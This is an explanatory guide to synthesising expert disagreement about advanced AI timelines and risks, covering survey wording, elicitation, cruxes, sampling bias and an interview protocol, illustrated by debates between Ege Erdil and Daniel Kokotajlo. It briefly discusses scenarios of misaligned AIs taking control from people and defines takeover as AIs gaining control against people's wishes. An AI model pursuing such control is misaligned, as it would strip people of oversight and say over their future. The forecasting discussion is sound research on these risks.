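# How to synthesise expert disagreement about advanced AI timelines and risks

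## What an expert synthesis is and what experts on advanced AI disagree about

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about when it will surpass human specialists and how dangerous that would be. The disagreement is large and persists among people who have read the same papers and argued with one another for years. An expert synthesis is a written account of what experts on a question think, why, where they disagree and how the evidence bears on their reasons. Governments, companies and funders can use one because they must act long before the experts settle the question.

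In a podcast episode of November 2026, for example, Dwarkesh Patel hosted Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind a widely read scenario called *AI 2027*. They disagreed most about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AIs do the research that leads to better AIs, which then do the next round of research faster. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, puts Erdil's probability at around 20% and Kokotajlo's above 50%.

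Patel had expected a debate but found a good deal of agreement. Both men consider the gap between their numbers modest, and both think that on either number the world needs a workable plan for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Both would stop antagonising China if a good outcome depends on a global treaty. They also disagreed about how future AIs that outnumber and outthink people will treat them, and about how reassuring it is that present AIs are mostly nice.

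The figures "20%" and "over 50%" are of little use on their own. Erdil gave his number after changing his view a great deal. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu did not think an intelligence explosion was plausible at all. Kokotajlo's forecast depends on a condition that is easy to leave out. When Patel introduced him as believing that AI will probably kill everyone within a few years, Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people will probably lose control to misaligned AIs (AIs whose goals differ from the ones their makers intended) unless the companies slow down substantially.

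### How a synthesis differs from its neighbours

The organisers of an opinion survey ask many people the same question and count the answers. If they asked a thousand AI researchers the 2029 question, they would learn what share thinks an explosion likely, and Erdil and Kokotajlo would each count as one response. An expert elicitation is a formal procedure for getting probabilities or estimates from experts. Here it would produce the 20% and the 50%, perhaps with a range around each. A consensus statement includes only what all its signatories will sign. Erdil and Kokotajlo could probably sign a sentence about the need for a plan, but the statement would leave out the 2029 question because they disagree about it. A literature review summarises publications, so it would cover the published forecasting models and miss whatever Erdil has only said aloud.

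Real projects mix these forms. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the subject of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, is both a survey and an elicitation. In successive waves, its organisers ask AI experts, skilled generalist forecasters and members of the public when they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability) and what factors will enable or block it.

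A synthesis starts from all of this and connects each answer to the reasons for it. Its entry on the 2029 question would record that Erdil himself traces the gap to one disagreement, over whether AI can speed up its own development through better software alone. The entry would then set out what each man expects to happen in that feedback loop, and any measurements that bear on it.

Kokotajlo and Erdil have already taken part in a small version of such a synthesis. In *AI Timelines* (November 2023), Habryka moderated a three-hour written dialogue among Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, Erdil, then at the research group Epoch, and Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy. He asked all three when AI systems could replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Erdil later recalled in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*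 that each was about a factor of three from the next. Habryka then wrote up what seemed to separate them, and the three estimated how far various milestones would shift their dates. The dialogue falls short of a full synthesis mainly because nobody collected evidence on the points in dispute, but readers can learn from it why the medians of 4 and 40 years differ, which they could not learn from the medians alone.

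### The basic terms

In this field, "timelines" are forecasts of when a stated capability will arrive. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which means he thinks it is as likely to come before that year as after. A risk forecast is about how likely some harm is, by a date or under a condition. Kokotajlo's warning about losing control is an example. Experts can disagree much more about risk than about the 2029 question, most of all when sceptics and concerned experts estimate the odds of human extinction.

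Nobody can calculate the probability of such events from past frequencies. Erdil's 20% is a degree of belief, which is usually explained as a bet. A ticket that pays $100 if the explosion comes in time is worth $20 to him. Converting the probabilities to odds also helps explain why the two men can call their gap modest. A probability of 20% is odds of one to four, and 50% is even odds, so a single piece of evidence that is four times as likely to turn up if the explosion is coming as if it isn't would move Erdil from 20% to 50%.

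A consideration is a fact, argument or analogy that moves someone's answer up or down. One example is Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. In 2023, Erdil thought Kokotajlo's forecast didn't allow enough for it, while Kokotajlo thought it shouldn't be applied when extrapolating a trend. A rationale is a forecaster's written reasons for a forecast. If Erdil wrote down what he told Patel, his rationale would be that the evidence for a runaway software loop is too thin to support high confidence.

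A crux is a narrower question whose answer would change someone's view on the main question. Kokotajlo described a good example in the comments under *AI Timelines*. He has ideas for machine-learning experiments but does not write code, so he and Erdil asked when AI assistants could do the work of the engineers he would need. Kokotajlo said probably within 4 years, and Erdil said probably not within 15. If it happened within 4 years, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's position; otherwise, Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's.

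The generalists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel are superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range world events such as whether a ceasefire will hold until June. Part of that record is good calibration, which means that events happen about as often as the forecasters' stated probabilities imply. For example, about one in five of the things a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 20% come true. Because calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, the 2029 question cannot by itself show who was right. If no explosion comes, that would fit Erdil's view that none was likely, but someone who put the probability of an explosion at 60% would also have given a 40% chance to there being none.

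### Where the disagreement comes from

Two forecasts may differ partly because their words mean different things, as in the 2029 case. Erdil said in the conversation that a software-only singularity, his name for the loop that needs no new chips, has a 10–20% chance of happening over the next three years, which means by late 2029. Patel's summary gives about 20% for AIs above any human expert before 2029, only a little over two years away, and in the conversation Patel attached Erdil's 10–20% to "extreme superintelligence". These are three different events, and someone could consistently give them three different probabilities. The nearest milestone in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is different again, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Whether one remaining weakness would disqualify a system depends on how much "virtually"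 covers, and in 2023 Erdil thought there was a substantial chance that some weaknesses would persist.

The problem grows with each added expert. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. This estimate shouldn't be placed between the 20% and 50% estimates, because it concerns a different event and a different deadline. Even identical wording doesn't ensure agreement, since Habryka asked his three forecasters the same question and their answers differed by a factor of ten.

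People may also have seen different evidence, because much of what bears on the software loop is private. *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), by James Tillman and Tom Davidson of Forethought, discusses why AI companies hold the data that could settle the matter and the case for publishing it. Kokotajlo had some access to private evidence in 2023, when he estimated that his team at OpenAI could go roughly ten times faster with an AI that worked as a remote engineer. Erdil now works inside a laboratory, while Kokotajlo no longer does. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead, Kokotajlo and colleagues, names an outside group's report on the pace of progress at Anthropic as the largest single influence on their forecasts. Access therefore matters, but it does not consistently predict who expects the explosion sooner.

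Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about 2029 mainly because their causal models differ. Kokotajlo's starts with companies fully automating AI research, which he thinks is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. Progress then accelerates, probably a lot. AI's present limitations, such as how much data it needs to learn something, disappear fairly quickly, and AIs that surpass the top experts follow. Erdil describes the same loop but doubts that it would keep going. In this scenario, computing power is fixed and the supply of real-world data is roughly fixed too. An explosion would require better AIs to get so much more out of the same resources that progress continues through many orders of magnitude before stalling, perhaps fitting ten years of advances into six months. Tillman and Davidson discuss one reason it might stall, which is that breakthroughs like the transformer (the design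 underlying today's language models) show their benefits only at large scale. Automated researchers with small budgets for experiments might then be unable to tell which of their ideas are good.

An expert's causal model also determines which evidence should change their forecast. By the end of 2024, AI agents had done better on benchmarks than many people expected, but no AI assistant could reliably shop and book meetings. A commenter under *AI Timelines* asked Kokotajlo whether he had thought that, if superintelligence was coming by 2027, such assistants really should have appeared in 2024. People who had thought so had to push their dates back, but by the commenter's account Kokotajlo hardly had, so he had little reason to change his.

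Experts also differ in their starting assumptions, the beliefs they hold before they look at any particular argument. Erdil said in 2023 that he is generally sceptical of arguments that imply wild conclusions, because one can tell a compelling story both for and against them. One of the others replied that wildness is a poor guide to truth compared with models and debate. Erdil explained how his scepticism affected his dates. He gave a 50% chance that he would look back in thirty years and find that Davidson's model of AI takeoff, which depends on the growth of computing power, had captured all or most of what mattered. He said that if he fully trusted that kind of model, he would roughly agree with Cotra. Much of the gap between her 13 years and his 40 therefore came from his distrust of the model, since he disagreed little with its contents.

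The arithmetic is worth seeing once. Let E be the event in the 2029 question and M the claim that a given model of the software loop is basically right. Then

P(E) = P(M) × P(E given M) + P(not M) × P(E given not M).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people agree that the explosion has a 60% chance if the model is right and practically none if it is wrong. One gives the model a 90% chance of being right and arrives at 54%, while the other gives it a one-in-three chance and arrives at 20%. They could argue about chips and algorithms without ever discussing their actual disagreement, which is over how likely the model is to be right.

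Unlike the other sources of disagreement, values should not change a probability, but they do affect what people do about it. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, while Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their different odds can hardly explain all of this, because many people would consider a one-in-five chance of something this drastic reason enough to stop. They also disagree about whether an early pause would work, and probably about how to weigh the downsides of delay against the danger. Values can also affect risk forecasts through words like "catastrophe". Patel's guests discussed whether superintelligence will be more like descendants or like invaders. Someone who would be content for AIs to inherit the world, as children do, might count as a success a future that someone else considers a disaster, so the two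 would give different odds of "catastrophe" even if they expected the same events.

### Why AI is a hard subject for synthesis

The main outcomes have no precedent, so experts disagree about which history is relevant. Habryka also asked in 2023 when humanity's energy use would reach a thousand times its present level. One commenter gave this less than a 0.1% chance of happening within 10 to 20 years, noting that the fastest doubling on record took about twenty years. A thousandfold rise requires about ten doublings. Another commenter replied that the record comes from an economy run by humans, and that a million superintelligences might design one that grows much faster. Both points are reasonable, and more energy statistics wouldn't settle the disagreement.

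Feedback is also slow. In 2011 the trading firm Jane Street had Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debate whether to expect an intelligence explosion. *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026) includes a notice from the firm advertising a new panel on the same question for October 2026, with Erdil and Kokotajlo both on it. Weather forecasters learn every day how accurate they were, but this question was still open after fifteen years. Even the test that Kokotajlo and Erdil devised to learn something sooner had a window of four years.

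Many of the experts have a stake in the answer. Before he joined Google DeepMind, Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work and in which Patel had invested. Kokotajlo's group became known for a scenario in which, as he told Lawfare, companies automate AI research in 2027 and an intelligence explosion follows. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board. These interests don't make any of them wrong, and excluding everyone who has one would leave few people who know the subject. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) notes that industry insiders typically expect far faster progress than outsiders do, but the insiders' interests make this pattern harder to interpret. Its examples are Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything in two or three years, and the economist William Nordhaus, who thought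 it might take more than a hundred. One can't tell from the forecasts alone whether insiders know more or joined the industry because they already expected fast progress.

The evidence also goes out of date within months, so a synthesis that takes a year to write will be outdated by the time it appears. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines hadn't changed much and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, they brought their dates sharply forward.

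These difficulties largely determine the order of work. A project has to begin by defining the question and choosing the experts, because every later step depends on the experts answering the same question. Its staff then collect the reasons behind the forecasts, set them out in argument maps and models, and look for questions whose answers would change experts' minds. Next, they can bring together experts who disagree to discuss those questions, and consider whether and how to combine the judgements of a larger group. They then assemble the evidence, check the experts' track records, and record the agreement, the dissent and the confidence that each claim deserves. The account needs continual updating, and anyone who relies on it also needs to know the limits of these methods.

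## Defining the question and choosing the experts

The wording of a question can move experts' answers by decades. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 with nearly the same questionnaire. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, tried to email everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered each person $50 and kept the description of the topic vague, so that views about AI risk would have less influence on who replied. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) responded.

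Each respondent got a random selection of the questions, and 1,714 of them estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", while 774 estimated when the same would be true of every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

An occupation is presumably made of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Respondents to both questions were told to think about feasibility and ignore adoption, so slow uptake shouldn't explain the gap. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains it. People who answered about occupations had just been thinking about truck drivers, surgeons and other particular jobs, and some may have pictured physical work, or adoption despite the instruction. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.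 The gap isn't a fluke of one round, since it also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

The format in which experts give their forecasts also affects the results. Half the respondents named the years by which they would put a 10%, 50% and 90% chance on a milestone, while the other half gave probabilities for set years. The 50% date for machines that beat people at every task was 17 years away when respondents named years and 34 years away when they gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

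To turn these answers into a date, an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's three points and choose how to combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Both steps take judgement, and these choices matter most for distant dates. Many of the people whose answers produced the 2116 figure gave no probability for anything more than fifty years away, so their later probabilities came from the fitted curves. When Adamczewski pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, the median expert put a 20% chance on full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

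These figures are now dated. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it was still promising the results "soon" in the *FAQ* on its methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still treats the 2023 round as the latest large survey of its kind. A synthesis written today can use the figures to show how wording affects answers, but shouldn't present them as what AI researchers think now.

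Grace and colleagues also tried three wordings of the idea behind the 2029 question. They asked whether it is broadly correct that AIs doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and the median answer was "41–60%". Researchers gave a median 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of machines beating people at every task, and a median 10% chance of AI being vastly better than humans by then. A writer could therefore truthfully have reported researchers' estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion as about 50%, 20% or 10%.

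### The milestones behind current forecasts

Recent forecasts differ in their definitions at least as much as those three questions did. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about AGI, while the AI Futures Project forecasts narrower milestones inside AI companies.

| Milestone | What it requires | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues, 2023) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 |
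| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues, 2023) | The same, for every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026) | Most LEAP panellists agree that a commercial system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Experts' median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
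| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project, April 2026) | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (Lifland and colleagues, November 2026) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |

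The last column appears to show AI replacing researchers in 2027 and programmers a year later, although programming is the easier milestone, because the forecasts were made on different dates. Kokotajlo gave his coding forecast in April, before the group's November revision.

The definitions also test for different things. A company passes the Automated Coder test once AI without engineers is worth more to it than engineers without AI, but its engineers could still be doing a great deal of useful work at that point. The LEAP definition covers lawyers, accountants and other knowledge workers, and adds a limit on cost. It counts only commercial systems, so an AI that a company kept for its own research wouldn't qualify. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites another milestone, from Jack Clark of Anthropic, who gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor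 unaided will exist by the end of 2028, though the successor might be only slightly better.

The LEAP date of 2050 is easy to misread because it is conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the 2050 date assumes that they will. If the medians are treated as one person's forecast, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). Interpolating between 2050 and the experts' 75% point, 2065, puts that at roughly 2057.

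The panellists were also predicting a vote, and a majority might take years to accept that AGI had arrived or accept it early because of one impressive product. The Forecasting Research Institute's post also describes the milestone in two ways, because a footnote refers to beating "top human performance" on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, so anyone who copies the date needs to check which wording the panellists saw.

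A precise definition can still be hard to connect to data. The AI Futures Project used to forecast its Automated Coder milestone from the length of software tasks that AIs can complete. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues said they didn't know what length corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite length does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AIs speed up a company's engineers.

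### Extinction, existential catastrophe and takeover

Forecasts of risk have the same problem, and people often treat the main terms as synonyms. Extinction means that no humans are left. An existential catastrophe usually means the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, which includes extinction but also a future in which people survive without any say in what happens. In a takeover, AIs gain control against people's wishes, and may or may not kill them. In a hypothetical example, someone might give takeover a 30% chance and think it would lead to extinction one time in four. Their estimate of the chance of extinction through takeover would be 7.5%, and a careless summary could report either 30% or 7.5% as "the risk from AI".

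AI Impacts asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to existential catastrophe. Press reports tend to shorten this to extinction. AI Impacts says it can't tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some respondents wrote in other outcomes. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports LEAP forecasts, uses a threshold of killing 10% of the world's population. That is about 800 million people, so a disaster that killed 400 million wouldn't count, while one that killed a billion would count without being existential. The threshold divided the panellists, some of whom expected smaller disasters to lead to protective measures before one so large could happen.

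Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of their extinction question. When they asked about extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances", the median was 5%. When they asked only about cases caused by human inability to control advanced AI, it was 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so the wording must have affected the answers, perhaps by giving people something concrete to imagine. Adding "within the next 100 years" to the broader version left the median at 5%.

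A much larger effect appeared in a 2023 study that AI Impacts discusses. Its organisers gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The resulting extinction estimates were nearly a million times lower than under the usual format. AI Impacts replies that the effect has been found only once, and that someone who thinks the risk is 0.0001% would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. That is a fair defence of the median, but a project could also ask its experts in both formats and show them the difference.

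### Turning the 2029 claim into questions

Operationalisation means rewriting a vague claim as a question with a date and a rule for deciding the answer. The first step is to break the claim into parts. In the 2029 case, Patel's summary combines a deadline with three claims: progress accelerates sharply, this happens because AIs do the research, and the resulting AIs surpass every human expert. Erdil could accept some of these parts and reject others, so each needs its own question.

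For speed, the project has to choose a measure and a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked whether six years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, could happen in two years within the next few years. The median probability was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. This question is measurable, but its threshold is too low for Erdil and Kokotajlo. Six years of progress in two is a threefold speed-up, while Erdil's example of ten years in six months is twentyfold. The evaluation group METR estimated this autumn that Anthropic is already progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and Lifland and colleagues report that METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Progress could therefore cross a threefold threshold without anything that Erdil would call an explosion. It would be better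 to ask about speed-ups of 3, 10 and 20 times. The speed-up also has to be measured over less than two years, since by December 2026 only about two years remain before the deadline, and six months at the higher speed would be enough.

For capability, "more competent than any human expert" could mean better than the best specialist in each field or better than any one person overall. One possible wording is: "By 31 December 2028, will a single AI system have beaten a leading specialist in at least 18 of 20 listed fields, on month-long assignments marked by judges who don't know who did the work?" The number 18 is arbitrary, but it replaces "virtually all" with a threshold the two men can argue about in advance.

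The cause is harder to observe. The Superhuman AI Researcher test depends on what a company would rather do, which nobody can see. The question could instead be about what the company does, such as what share of its experiments it lets AIs choose and run without human approval.

The question must also state its conditions. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, while Patel's summary of the 2029 disagreement mentions no such condition. Someone who gives a 55% chance of an intelligence explosion if there is no slowdown, and a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent one, has an unconditional forecast of 44%. Asking experts for both the conditional and unconditional forecasts helps separate their disagreements about AI from their disagreements about whether politics will slow it down.

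To decide the answer, Erdil and Kokotajlo could each name two judges. Those four would choose a fifth, and all five would rule by the middle of 2029. Unreleased systems should count if the company lets the judges test them. If a company refuses, and the judges think such a system may exist, they should declare the question void, because answering "no" would reward secrecy.

Before collecting any forecasts, the project should test the wording on awkward cases. An AI might win in 19 fields but fail in the one that matters most for AI research. A company might triple its pace just by buying far more chips, or reveal in 2030 that it had a superhuman system in 2028. If the two men disagree about how to count such a case, the wording needs more work. AI Impacts tests its own questions by having trial respondents think aloud as they answer, which often takes only about an hour per person. As a last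 check, the staff can ask each man for his probability of the original claim and of the rewritten one. If the two differ widely, the rewrite has left out something he cares about.

### Whom to ask

Splitting the claim into parts makes it easier to see who knows about each one. Researchers who train large models can judge whether AIs will run experiments well, and economists who study growth can judge whether faster research would run into other bottlenecks. People who test AI systems know how far benchmark scores carry over to real work. Specialists in government and diplomacy can judge the chance of a deliberate slowdown, though few of them would count as AI experts.

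In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reported on a panel of this last kind. Its foreign-policy experts thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely route to a binding agreement on AI, and more than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. These answers are directly relevant to the slowdown condition. The experts also disagreed about who will be able to build frontier AI in 2035, with 46% expecting a few actors and 54% expecting dozens of states and other groups. The Council suggests that this split reflects opposite beliefs about whether better AI will keep needing more data and computing power. If so, these forecasts depend on a technical question outside most of the respondents' field, and a synthesis should give them less weight than the respondents' views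 on diplomacy.

Choosing experts by employer or seniority involves trade-offs. Staff at AI companies have private evidence, but they often have a stake in the outcome, and confidentiality may keep them from explaining their reasons. Academics can speak more freely, but their evidence is older. Senior people have seen earlier waves of enthusiasm, while junior people may have run experiments more recently. Sampling by publication, as AI Impacts does, brings in many fairly new researchers. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues reported a median of five years working in their area of AI.

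A project must also decide whether to choose people for their known positions. A random sample is best for estimating what share of AI researchers hold a view. A synthesis mainly needs the best arguments on each side, so it makes sense to recruit Erdil and Kokotajlo because they disagree. But if a project recruits ten people who expect an explosion and ten who don't, it can't use that split as evidence that experts are evenly divided.

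Generalist forecasters are useful because few of them have built a career on one answer about AI. How much they change the result depends on the question, so it is best to report the groups separately. LEAP's superforecasters gave almost the same conditional AGI date as its experts (2047 and 2050), but in the pilot study on compressed progress, the generalists gave 8% and the AI specialists 20%. Some methods weight experts by their answers to test questions, but recruiters still have to decide who takes the test.

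### Who answers, and who has an interest

The people who reply to a survey may differ from those who don't. In the 2023 survey, about 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. The share among everyone invited could be as low as about 9% (0.15 × 58%) if none of the 85% who didn't respond would have given that answer, or as high as about 94% if all of them would have. Narrowing that range requires knowing something about the people who didn't respond.

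AI Impacts has looked for such evidence. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of superhuman machines still put the median risk at 5%, which makes it hard to attribute the result to a concerned minority. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate, but they were only around a tenth of the population. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often, and they tended to expect human-level AI sooner and to see more risk, so correcting for this would shift the results towards greater concern. But Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts thinks such refusals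 are few, but it has little evidence, since only a dozen people told it in 2024 why they hadn't taken part.

Recruiting through one community is a more serious problem for small projects, which usually find new experts by asking the ones they already have. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the AI safety community answered a survey before a summit on existential risk and agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The 2023 survey asked AI researchers about almost the same event over the next hundred years, and their median estimate was 5%. Some of the difference may come from the time between the surveys, but people who consider the danger negligible also seldom attend summits on existential risk. The leaders' answers are a good guide to what their community believes. To reach beyond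 a single network, a project can start with several unconnected people and ask each to name the most capable person who disagrees with them.

Sponsors can affect the questions and the sample. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports "urgent concerns" about catastrophic risk among 111 national security experts. The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, supported the project and was a partner in it. The experts may well be that worried, but readers should know about this partnership before they see the findings.

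Conflicts of interest can also affect a forecast through its evidence, such as the METR report on Anthropic that the AI Futures Project relied on for its new dates. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, and that it came out shortly before the company's planned share listing. METR may still be right, but a synthesis that recorded only Kokotajlo's own interests would miss those of Anthropic, whose progress he was relying on. A synthesis can address this by listing each expert's employer, shareholdings, funders and public commitments, doing the same for the main evidence, and checking whether the conclusion holds without the people or reports that have the most at stake.

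### Signs that the sample or the definition decided the result

Surveys of similar people can produce opposite headlines when they ask different questions. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers "our survey suggests not", citing a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Grace and colleagues' survey for AI Impacts had found that most researchers gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 5% chance. But the London team asked about attitudes, including what worried researchers most, while AI Impacts asked for probabilities. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5%, worry most about misinformation, and give answers that support both headlines. The samples may also differ, since AI Impacts puts the London survey's response rate at 4%.

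An apparent trend in expert opinion is suspect when the question has changed between surveys. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, only 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents preferred slower progress, and 38% preferred faster. Opinion may have changed, but the 2023 question asked which pace would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and its five options ran from "much slower" to "much faster", with no option to stop. Until a project has the new survey's questionnaire, invitation list and response rate, it should record the figure as a press report and draw no trend from it.

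Comparing new and returning respondents can reveal a problem that the overall figure hides. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, found that researchers contacted for the first time gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. Those who had also taken part in 2016 moved their 50% date from 2062 to 2076. A project that surveyed only returning respondents would have reported that the field was becoming more sceptical, while one that surveyed only new respondents would have found almost no change since 2016.

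## Collecting the reasons behind expert forecasts

Once a project has a clear question and a list of experts, its staff need to find out why those experts believe what they do. Staff can interview the experts, ask them to write down reasons next to their forecasts, or study their past public statements. These methods differ a lot in price, and each tends to miss a different kind of reason.

### Interviews

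Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute have published a protocol for one-hour interviews that other projects can copy. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe how they used it with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters. Their ultimate question was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. In each interview they built a "conditional tree", a diagram that begins with the person's present probability and shows how it would change as one event after another came true. The hour went roughly like this:

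1. **Introduction (5 minutes).** The interviewer shows a picture of a conditional tree, explains the goal and the confidentiality policy, and asks for permission to record. The interviewee also hears about a $1,000 prize for producing one of the project's most valuable questions.
2. **Initial probability and driving forces (5–10 minutes).** The interviewer asks for a probability of the outcome without asking for reasons, and then asks which forces will push it up or down over the next few decades. They also settle the dates for the tree.
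3. **First event (15–20 minutes).** The interviewee brainstorms events that could happen by the first date, that are at least 10% likely, and that would raise their probability a lot. The interviewer reads the list back. The interviewee picks the best event, or joins several with "and" or "or", adds detail, and gives a new probability of the outcome supposing that the event happens.
4. **Follow-up events (10–15 minutes each).** They do the same for a second and a third date, looking for stronger and stronger signs along one plausible path.
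5. **Closing questions (5 minutes).** The interviewer asks who has influenced the interviewee most, and whom they disagree with but respect.

The initial number has to be unconditional. Someone who says that disaster is very probable "if we do nothing" has given a conditional probability, so the interviewer should ask again. If people are reluctant to give a number, it helps to tell them a rough one will do. The interviewer can use the driving forces as an outline of the person's thinking and return to them if the brainstorming stalls.

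McCaslin and colleagues regret asking how each event would change the probability of extinction without also asking how likely the event was. An interviewer needs both numbers to check that a forecaster's answers are consistent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Erdil starts at 20% on the 2029 question. He names an event, such as a company's research speeding up tenfold by the end of 2027 without extra chips, and says that it would take him to 80%. If he gives the event a 10% chance, it contributes 8 of his 20 percentage points. The other 12 must come from the 90% of cases in which the event doesn't happen, so his probability in those cases should be about 13%. The interviewer can ask him whether that figure sounds right. If he had given the event a 30% chance, it would contribute 24 points, which is more than his total. The superforecasters who later judged the project's questions often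 made this mistake at first.

The interview steps take 50 to 70 minutes in total, and the interviewers often ran out of time. They initially used fixed dates of 2030, 2050 and 2070, which didn't suit people who expected advanced AI soon and made some early interviews less useful. Interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events when the interviewers wanted more likely, mundane ones. A few people, mostly older professors, wouldn't follow the format, and the staff sometimes couldn't turn their answers into questions. The interviewers also tried asking people to rank one another's events, but stopped because it took too long. A project on the 2029 question would need to fit its dates into the next two years, and could save 10 to 15 minutes by leaving out the third event.

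Most of the work comes after the interview. A team of eight wrote and revised questions based on the interviewers' notes, ending up with 75. These were more informative than popular questions on forecasting platforms, but McCaslin and colleagues would now write only one or two per interview. Turning an event into a question can also remove the reason the event was interesting. One expert's event was the arrival by 2030 of AI that can plan and is strategically aware, as the researcher Joe Carlsmith defines it, but the corresponding question is whether Carlsmith will say he is at least 90% confident that such an AI exists. A synthesis should therefore keep the expert's own explanation with the question. To preserve that explanation, interviewers should fill in their notes within an hour of the conversation, while they still remember it.

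The main advantage of an interview is that the interviewer can ask experts for their reasons and give them time to answer. Many of the experts said the format made them think in new ways. That is useful, but it also means some of their reasons were new and can't have produced the forecasts they held before the interview.

This protocol can also miss important reasons, because it only asks about future events. Much of the gap between Erdil and Cotra in 2023 came from Erdil's distrust of a model, which the protocol might not have uncovered because it isn't an event. The interviewers also asked mainly about events that would increase the risk, and of the 21 experts, 13 already put extinction above 10% and only one put it below 1%. As a result, the interviews collected far more about what might alarm people than about what might reassure them. A more balanced version would ask each person for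 one event that would raise their estimate and one that would lower it, and then for any reason that isn't an event.

### Written rationales

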